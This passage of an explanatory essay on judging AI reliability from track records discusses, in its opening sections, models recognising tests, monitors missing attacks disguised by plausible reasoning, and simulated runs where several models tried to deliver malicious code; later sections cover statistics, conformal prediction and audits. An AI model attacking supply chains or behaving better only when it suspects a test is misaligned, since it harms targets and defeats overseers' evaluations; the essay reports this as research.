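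The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was in fact a person. Arguments for a true conclusion are less likely to be invalid, so a fair check would also need cases in which the maintainer was simulated. Invalid arguments are a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, whatever produces them. In a similar incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the attack, because the stated reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

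### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It raises a different doubt from an ordinary distribution shift because an evaluator can't directly observe whether the model classifies a case as a test. A hospital checking for an ordinary shift can compare its patients with those in a published study.

Users mostly need to know how often a model misbehaves when it thinks its work is real, and only runs of that type help answer that. Suppose a model completes 300 runs without misconduct but recognises 270 of them as tests. Only the other 30 count, so the 95% upper limit on its rate of misconduct in work it takes to be real is about 10%, not the 1% it would be if all 300 counted. If the model recognised all 300 as tests, that rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%. Narrowing the range would require tests that the model can't tell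 from real work, because even 3,000 more runs of the same kind would give no information about the rate.

Such tests are hard to build. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an April 2026 experiment in which an AI agent confined to a test environment worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures. The July incident has made such tests even harder to build. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI now controls internet access more tightly and monitors runs as they happen. These precautions are sensible, but a test with a restricted or simulated internet is easier to recognise.

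Published rates of evaluation awareness vary widely with the model and with what researchers count. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the security think tank IST, reports that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, privately considered that it might be in a test. In simulated exercises run by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question itself may have suggested the idea, but the gap also means that a model's failure to mention a test in its reasoning is poor evidence that it doesn't suspect one.

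A model that thinks its target is simulated may attack more freely than it would in real work, so the test overstates the danger, whereas a model that thinks its alignment is being tested may hold back, so the test understates it. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a system card for another OpenAI model that gives a simulation awareness rate of 0.76% in the company's internal use. The 89% and 0.76% figures measure different things in different models, but they suggest that a simulated test can seem very unlike real work.

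The most direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from a 2025 study in which OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research altered models' written reasoning. The models took fewer covert actions when the reasoning mentioned an evaluation and more when it did not. That year, Anthropic also suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misconduct increased somewhat but stayed fairly low, so the model's good conduct did not depend entirely on recognising the test.

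It is unclear how much the newest models have improved. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of AISI's simulated runs, and the later Opus 5.5 never did. But both suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 had. Järviniemi and colleagues read transcripts by hand and found that this suspicion generally led models not to attack, so they can't say how much of the improvement is real. The size of the improvement also depends on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* cites an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The 0.3% and 30% rates for Mythos 5.1 come from simulations with different scenarios and different definitions of misconduct.

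### An opponent who looks for the weakness

A failure that occurs once in a million cases of ordinary use hardly matters to most users, but an opponent who finds it may be able to cause it every time. A famous example comes from the board game Go. By 2022 the program KataGo was stronger than any human and had played many millions of games, nearly all of them against versions of itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it. It led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. One of the researchers, a good amateur player, learned the strategy and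 won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

KataGo's record was accurate, and the program could still beat any human who played in the usual way. But a program that learns by playing itself trains only on positions that its own style of play produces. More such games would have lengthened the record without including the ring.

KataGo's developers then added positions of this type to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different neural network design. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three defended programs. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring. A Go program should be easy to defend, since the rules are fixed and the program is far stronger than its attacker.

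The safeguards on language models have faced similar attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that got past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. A good score against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand an attacker who can adapt. A good score against attackers who had time to study the model is better evidence, but only about attackers who try about as hard.

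### What a test record still shows

Some evidence from tests is hard to dismiss. A model that completes a task in a test can do that task, whether or not it believed the setting was real. UK AISI calls finding out whether a model will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem", but a bad result in such tests is usually more informative than a good one. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that AISI's simulations before the model's release revealed more attacks than it had seen from two earlier OpenAI models. The model may have attacked only because it thought the targets were fake. However, Mythos 5 said that a real person was fake, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such conduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

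The simulations also matched the incident in that Mythos 5 attacked far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that simulated conduct bears some relation to conduct with real targets, but it doesn't count as a successful prediction, because AISI modelled the simulations on the incident.

Very large records can set an upper limit on how common serious misconduct is overall. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own testing and training. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and none of similar severity that the company didn't already know about. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so the search may have missed some incidents. Most of the transcripts also gave the model little opportunity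 for such an attack, whereas AISI's exercise, which was not part of the search, produced nine bad runs in 43. Neither figure is a good estimate of the rate of such attacks for ordinary customers, who use models with the safeguards on. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of the model, would have flagged the attack immediately.

A clean record is more informative when evaluators know why it is clean. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' reasoning in the simulated runs where the models did not deliver malicious code, and categorized the main reasons they didn't.

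| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
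| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These reasons are only indicative, because many transcripts contained more than one and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour. Even so, GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it met or expected difficulties that a more capable model might overcome. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged the attack wrong, though awareness of a possible test may also have influenced it. OpenAI's next two models in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tried to deliver the code in 7% and 32% of runs, respectively.

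## How to set trust by type of case

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system that has decided 96% of past claims correctly. The insurer must choose which new claims the system can settle alone and which a person should check. It is better to estimate the system's accuracy for each type of claim, compare that estimate with the cost of a check, and keep a separate plan for claims unlike any in the record. One rule for every claim would either waste staff time on easy claims or let errors through on hard ones.

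### Splitting the record

The insurer first chooses which features to sort past claims by. Each must be visible before anyone knows whether the system was right, since grouping cases by outcome leads to the forecaster's dilemma. "Houseboat", "over £10,000" and "handwritten form" qualify, but "later disputed" does not. Writing the list before looking at the errors also helps, because staff may be unable to recognise new members of a group found by searching the errors, as with the X-ray subsets.

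### Pulling small groups towards the average

Suppose the record contains six houseboat claims, and the system got three of them right. An estimate of 50% relies entirely on six claims, while an estimate of 96% ignores them. Statisticians compromise by treating the overall average as if it were m extra houseboat claims:

estimated accuracy = (right answers in group + m × overall accuracy) ÷ (cases in group + m)

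If m is 20, the estimate is (3 + 19.2) ÷ 26, or 85%. If m is 5, it is (3 + 4.8) ÷ 11, or 71%. The choice of m matters less as claims accumulate. With 300 right out of 600, the estimates are 51% and 50%.

The right weight depends on how much the system's true accuracy varies from one type to another. If it hardly varies, the average is a good guide to houseboats and m should be large. Let μ be the average accuracy across types and τ the standard deviation of their true accuracies. If those accuracies follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, then

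m = μ(1 − μ) ÷ τ² − 1

When μ is 96%, the weight is 20 if τ is 4.3 percentage points and 5 if τ is 8 points.

Luck makes types look more different than they are, so the spread in their observed accuracies overstates τ. If every type were exactly 96% accurate and had six past cases, the observed accuracies would still have a standard deviation of about 8 points. An insurer who used 8 points as τ would set m at 5, even though the best estimate for every type would be 96%. With 100 cases per type, luck contributes only about 2 points, so larger groups give a much better estimate of τ. If the observed accuracies of these larger groups have a standard deviation of 5 points, subtracting the variance due to luck (2²) from the observed variance (5²) gives a τ of about 4.6 points and an m of about 17.

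Luck also produces false alarms when a record is split into many small types. Suppose an insurer has 200 types with six claims each, and the system is 96% accurate on all of them. About four types will show at least two errors, and so appear at most 67% accurate. There is also a 21% chance that at least one type will look as bad as the houseboats. Pulling the estimates towards the average makes these results less extreme, and using fewer, broader types makes them less common.

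Houseboats are probably harder for the system than most types, because a type that is rare in the record was probably rare in training too. The formula doesn't account for this, but the insurer can adjust it by pulling the estimates for rare types towards the average for rare types instead. If that average is 80% and m is 20, the estimate for houseboats falls from 85% to 73%. The choice of average matters most for a type with no past claims, because the estimate is then simply that average.

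### From an estimate to a decision

Suppose a review costs £5 and catches every error, and an error that gets through costs £100. Under the cost rule for checking a machine, the insurer should review any type of claim with an error rate above 5 ÷ 100, or 5%. The two estimates for houseboats give error rates of 15% and 29%, so the insurer should review these claims whichever weight is right. The decision would change only if m were above 270, meaning that true accuracy varied between types by less than about 1.2 percentage points. Calculating this threshold first can save time spent debating the estimate.

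Real reviewers miss errors. If they catch a share c of them, the threshold becomes

review cost ÷ (c × cost of an error)

If review catches only 50% of errors, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%. Poor review is therefore worthwhile less often, though improving it may be better than dropping it. The harm from an error can also differ by type of case. If wrongly refusing a claim for a burnt-down home does £1,000 of harm, the threshold with perfect review is 0.5%, so the insurer should review such claims even though the system is wrong on only 4% of them.

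### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The insurer's list covers only the differences that someone thought of. An out-of-distribution detector is a program meant to catch the rest. It scores how closely each input resembles the training data, for example by measuring its distance from the nearest training examples, and flags inputs past a cut-off. Staff can then treat flagged cases as another type, which they can identify before the outcome is known.

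A detector of unfamiliar cases can be useful even if most of the cases it flags are familiar. Suppose it flags 80% of unfamiliar cases and 5% of familiar ones, and the system is right on 50% of unfamiliar cases and 97% of familiar ones. If 2% of cases are unfamiliar, the detector flags 16 unfamiliar and 49 familiar cases in every 1,000. If flags are unrelated to errors within each group, the system is wrong on about 9.5 of these 65 cases, or 15%, well above the 5% threshold. Reviewing them costs £325 and prevents errors that would cost about £950.

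The 80% is the weak point in this calculation because a developer can measure it only on unfamiliar inputs already collected, and the next ones may differ. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked whether any method could avoid this problem. In their setting, a detector trains only on familiar data and must then classify familiar inputs and flag all others. They call detection learnable if some method's error approaches the lowest possible for its class of models as the training data grow, whatever unfamiliar inputs turn up.

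They proved that no method can do this if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Suppose the same photograph of a damp wall could come from a burst pipe, which the system knows, or from a new building material that rots. Whether to flag it depends on how common the new material is, which the training data don't show. Even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable when the class of detectors is fairly simple but can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar.

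Fang and colleagues also showed that detection is learnable for images when unfamiliar ones clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, but they concluded that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the limits to detectors scored by AUC, so avoiding a fixed cut-off does not remove the problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker standard, in which no single amount of training data has to be enough for every situation. Several of the negative results become positive under this standard, but detection still fails in some settings where familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap.

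An insurer should therefore test a detector on the kinds of unfamiliar claim that would do the most damage. A flag is a good reason to review a claim, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the claim is familiar.

### Letting the system decline

With abstention, the system itself picks the cases for review, usually by declining to answer when its confidence is below a cut-off. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Lower coverage should mean higher accuracy on the cases that remain, up to a limit. If a system is right on a share a of all cases and answers a share c, its accuracy on the answered cases is at most

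1 if c ≤ a, and a ÷ c if c > a

If a system would answer 80% of all cases correctly but declines 10% of them, its accuracy on the rest is at most 89%, and it reaches that only if it would have got every declined case wrong.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) measured how far image classifiers fall short of this limit. If a system declines a fixed share of cases, starting with those that have the lowest confidence scores, only the order of the scores matters. Lowering every score by ten points improves an overconfident system's calibration, but the system still declines the same cases. On a standard set of images, rescaling the scores cut a small network's average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008, while its average shortfall from the limit barely changed, from 0.086 to 0.085. Combining five separately trained networks changed the order and reduced the shortfall to 0.065.

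Abstention also worked less well as the images became less like the training data. For a larger network on a simpler set of images, the shortfall grew from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 on the most heavily corrupted ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which presents the same research, also found that abstention did worse on cancer images from a different hospital. Rabanser describes such classifiers as "over-confidently wrong". They keep answering cases they should decline, so a low rate of abstention in a new setting does not mean the classifier is working well there.

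*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a simple condition for when a stricter cut-off helps. Whenever an operator raises the cut-off, predictions on the newly declined cases must be no more accurate, on average, than predictions on the cases that remain. The operator can check this on past cases set aside for testing.

Doku also found that the best measure of confidence depends on why the system is uncertain. The number of similar past cases works well when the system lacks data, as with a new customer. On film ratings sorted by date, however, this measure broke the condition three times, as often as declining cases at random. People's tastes had changed, so a long history could be out of date. Measures that accounted for how recent the data were, or how much several models disagreed, broke the condition only once or twice. An insurer with 5,000 past claims of some type should check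 how old they are before trusting the average.

Another common approach is to train a classifier to recognise "exceptional" cases, defined as those on which the system made large errors. In Doku's tests, what counted as exceptional changed between datasets, and the classifiers' AUC fell from about 0.71 on their training data to between 0.61 and 0.62 on later or otherwise different data.

Some methods give a formal guarantee. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) describes one that uses unlabelled inputs from the new setting and either certifies a limit on the error rate among answered cases or refuses to. It assumes covariate shift and a fixed limit on how many times more common any kind of input can be in the new setting than in the old, so the guarantee doesn't cover inputs that never occurred in the old setting. Sending every case to review rightly does not count as a success, since a system that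 never answers makes no automatic errors.

### Whether AI agents' confidence helps

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as changing a flight booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

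Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination, measured by AUC, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the same Princeton team's summary, describes this as "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates", which is fair for GAIA but understates the improvement on τ-bench. Discrimination is more useful than calibration to an operator with limited time to review, because it shows which tasks to check.

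The τ-bench result is the less certain of the two because it comes from only 26 tasks. The researchers dropped the other 24 after earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Dropping them made the agents look better calibrated, since an agent that solves a task but gets marked wrong appears overconfident. An operator who measures a system against careless reviews would make it look overconfident in the same way. Agents released since mid-2026 may do better.

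Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. An operator can therefore run an important task twice and review it if the results differ. This costs more and misses any error the agent makes every time. An agent's reliability also differed considerably between the two benchmarks, so its record on one kind of task needs a separate check before an operator relies on it for another.

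They suggest that organisations require an agent to meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves from a restricted pilot to real work, and set those levels higher where nobody reviews its output. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant but could be unacceptable if it issues refunds on its own.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the insurer's system gives a probability to each possible cause of damage, and the insurer wants sets that contain the true cause at least 80% of the time. It takes nine past claims that the system did not train on. For each, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the true cause, so that a high score means a bad miss. The scores, in order, are

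0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.90

With n past claims, the cut-off is the score at position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up, which here is the eighth score, 0.60. For a new claim, the set includes every cause with a score of 0.60 or less, meaning a probability of at least 40%. If the system gives 50% to a storm, 42% to a burst pipe and 8% to wear, the set is "storm or burst pipe". The insurer could settle claims whose set contains one cause and send the others to a person.

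The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the nine old claims and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. When it is, the set contains the true cause. The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are badly wrong, though the sets may become large.

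The guarantee holds on average across cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing about the rest. Its prediction sets could contain the right answer for everyone it has memorised and for nobody else, and still meet a 90% target. Guaranteeing 90% for every case is generally impossible with a finite sample unless the operator makes strong assumptions or accepts sets so large that they are almost uninformative.

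The insurer can get a separate guarantee for each type of claim by calculating a separate cut-off for each, but this takes enough past cases of that type. With six past houseboat claims and a 90% target, the formula sets the cut-off at the seventh-lowest score. There are only six scores, so the set has to include every possible answer. A type needs at least nine past cases before the set can exclude any answer at a 90% target.

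### When the pandemic broke the guarantee

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) tested what happens when exchangeability fails. The models predicted eight details of business orders, such as payment terms. Lee trained them on orders from before February 2020, calculated the cut-offs on orders from February to July, and tested the sets on later orders. The target was for 90% of sets to contain the right answer. These are the shares that did for five of the eight tasks, averaged over 50 versions of each model.

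| Detail predicted | February to July 2020 | After July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The drops ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points, although all eight tasks went through the same change at the same time. In the worst cases the sets also became smaller, so the system would have looked more confident to a user as it became less accurate. When Lee repeated the test on data from 2018 and 2019, the drops were 6 to 143 times smaller, so the ordinary passage of time doesn't explain most of the decline.

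Three standard tests for distribution shift detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the size of the measured shift was almost no help in predicting how much coverage would drop. The best warning sign was how heavily a model relied on its single most important input. In two of the three worst tasks, the models relied mainly on the sales document number, and almost all of these numbers were new in the later orders. Across the eight tasks, the rank correlation between reliance on one input and the drop in coverage was 0.83. However, the models for sales office also relied heavily on one input, and their coverage barely dropped. The sign was much weaker for other kinds of model, including neural networks, so it is a reason to look closer, but its absence doesn't show that a model is safe.

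Repairs were only partly successful. Retraining every quarter raised coverage for shipping conditions by 19 points but left sales group at about 2%. A method that widens the sets whenever they miss too often restored 72 points of coverage for sales group, but the sets then contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers, too many to be much use as a prediction. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) argues more generally that a coverage guarantee is of limited use when the ranges are too wide to inform a decision, so the system also needs a reliable way to abstain.

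An alarm that responds to harmful changes and ignores harmless ones would be more useful than a general test for shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a family of models that work on tables of data. The method briefly retrains part of the model to stay right on a small set of familiar cases with known answers while changing its predictions on a new batch. If the batch is familiar, these goals conflict and the model does worse on the known cases. If the batch has changed in a way that makes the model unsure, the goals conflict less, so an unusually good result on the known cases sets off the alarm.

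On 14 datasets, this alarm matched or beat the alternatives at detecting harmful shifts and struck the best balance when the shift was harmless. It doesn't need the correct answers for the new batch. But it judges whole batches, not single cases, and the proof that it works covers only severe shifts. Nguyen and colleagues checked the proof's main condition on ten datasets and found that it held on none of them, so the evidence for moderate shifts comes only from the experiments.

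Zhou and colleagues use a more direct method, which requires a small sample of new cases whose right answers are known. Without changing the old model, they use part of the sample to train a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the old model will be right. They use the rest to calculate the cut-offs. In one version of the method, cases are grouped by the old model's predicted reliability, and each group gets its own guarantee. The sets can then grow for doubtful cases without growing for the others.

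This method addresses the right problem because it looks for failures rather than mere differences. In experiments, it substantially improved coverage of the harder cases. However, the guarantee for truly difficult cases weakens if the audit model puts many of them in the wrong group. It also requires future cases to resemble the new sample, so the method can't help with a change that began after sampling.

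### Random audits

All these methods need recent cases with known answers, and ordinary work may not supply them. If staff review only the claims that the system declines to decide or that a detector flags, they won't learn how often the system is wrong on the others. The insurer should also review a random sample of the claims that the system would settle alone.

A simple random sample contains few rare cases. Suppose the insurer can audit 1,000 claims, and 2% of all claims are unfamiliar. For the system that is right on 97% of familiar claims and 50% of unfamiliar ones, this table shows the standard error of each estimate, in percentage points, under two ways of choosing which claims to audit.

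| Audits of familiar and unfamiliar claims | Error for unfamiliar claims | Error for overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 980 and 20 | 11.2 | 0.6 |
| 500 and 500 | 2.2 | 0.75 |

Splitting the audits equally between familiar and unfamiliar claims makes the estimate for unfamiliar claims five times as precise and only slightly reduces overall precision. The insurer must then weight the results by each type's actual share of claims, because the unweighted results would put accuracy at 73.5% when the true figure is 96.1%.

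The insurer can also use audits to decide when to stop reviewing a type of claim. If auditors check 59 independent claims of one type and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is just under 5%, the threshold for review. The insurer should still audit a few claims after that, because the claims or the system may change. Audits work only if the auditors catch the errors.

### Stated boundaries of use

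Operators can set these rules voluntarily, but the people their systems judge can't check whether they did. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that regulators require explicit boundaries of use for AI systems that affect people's rights or opportunities. The boundaries would cover tasks, groups of people, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence that the tests apply within them. Institutions would also have to say what they will do if that evidence fails, such as narrowing the system's use or reviewing past decisions. These boundaries resemble a driverless car's operating domain, but would apply to hiring, medicine and welfare.

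Mukundan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. Good results in tests against specialists' readings justify using it for that purpose, but a clinic that wants it to guide treatment needs further evidence. Similarly, a trial of doctors working with an AI system supports using the two together, but doesn't show that the system would do as well alone, because the doctors may have corrected its mistakes.

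The proposal goes further than a requirement to publish an accuracy figure, but nobody has tested it in practice. Companies update models often, and a boundary that names one version would require new evidence after each update. Regulators could reduce this burden by accepting a short test on the case types that matter most. Boundaries also work only if someone can tell when a case is outside them. "Claims in English" is easy to enforce, but "claims similar to those in training" requires detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is difficult.

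### Cases without a type

A sceptic might object that the procedure helps least in the most dangerous cases, because a truly new case has no type and no past cases to count. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives this objection some support, concluding from earlier proofs that any guarantee covering every possible shift must either assume some structure or allow for not acting in some cases.

A track record can't guarantee performance on a new type of case, but few cases are new in every respect. An insurer's first claim for a delivery drone, for example, is also a claim for a small electrical device, filed on a standard form. The insurer can also check how its AI system did on the first ten claims of each earlier type. This gives "first of its kind" cases their own track record, which is probably worse than the system's average.

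For the remaining cases, knowing how the system works can replace a track record. If the system reads a price from the form and compares it with the policy limit, it should handle a drone claim as well as a bicycle claim. If it estimates repair costs from similar past claims, it has none to use for a drone, so the insurer can expect errors before seeing any. This reasoning is less reliable for large neural networks, whose developers often can't say which features a prediction depends on.

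The insurer can also run a small, reversible trial. A person could decide the first 59 drone claims while the insurer records the system's decisions without acting on them. At £5 a review, this costs £295, about as much as three undetected errors. If the system is wrong half the time, the insurer will almost certainly find out within the first few claims, since the system would have a 3% chance of getting five in a row right. But such a trial is no use for an event that happens once, or where the first error would be a disaster.

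Then the insurer needs a fallback, such as a person, an older method or a delay. The fallback should fail on different cases from the system, so a second model trained on the same data is a poor choice. A fallback can also make errors or create new problems. A specialist may be no more reliable on drones than the system, and a driverless car that stops whenever its software's confidence is low may block an ambulance. If neither the system nor the fallback has a record on such cases, the insurer can still choose the decision that is easier to reverse, for example by making a provisional payment while it investigates.
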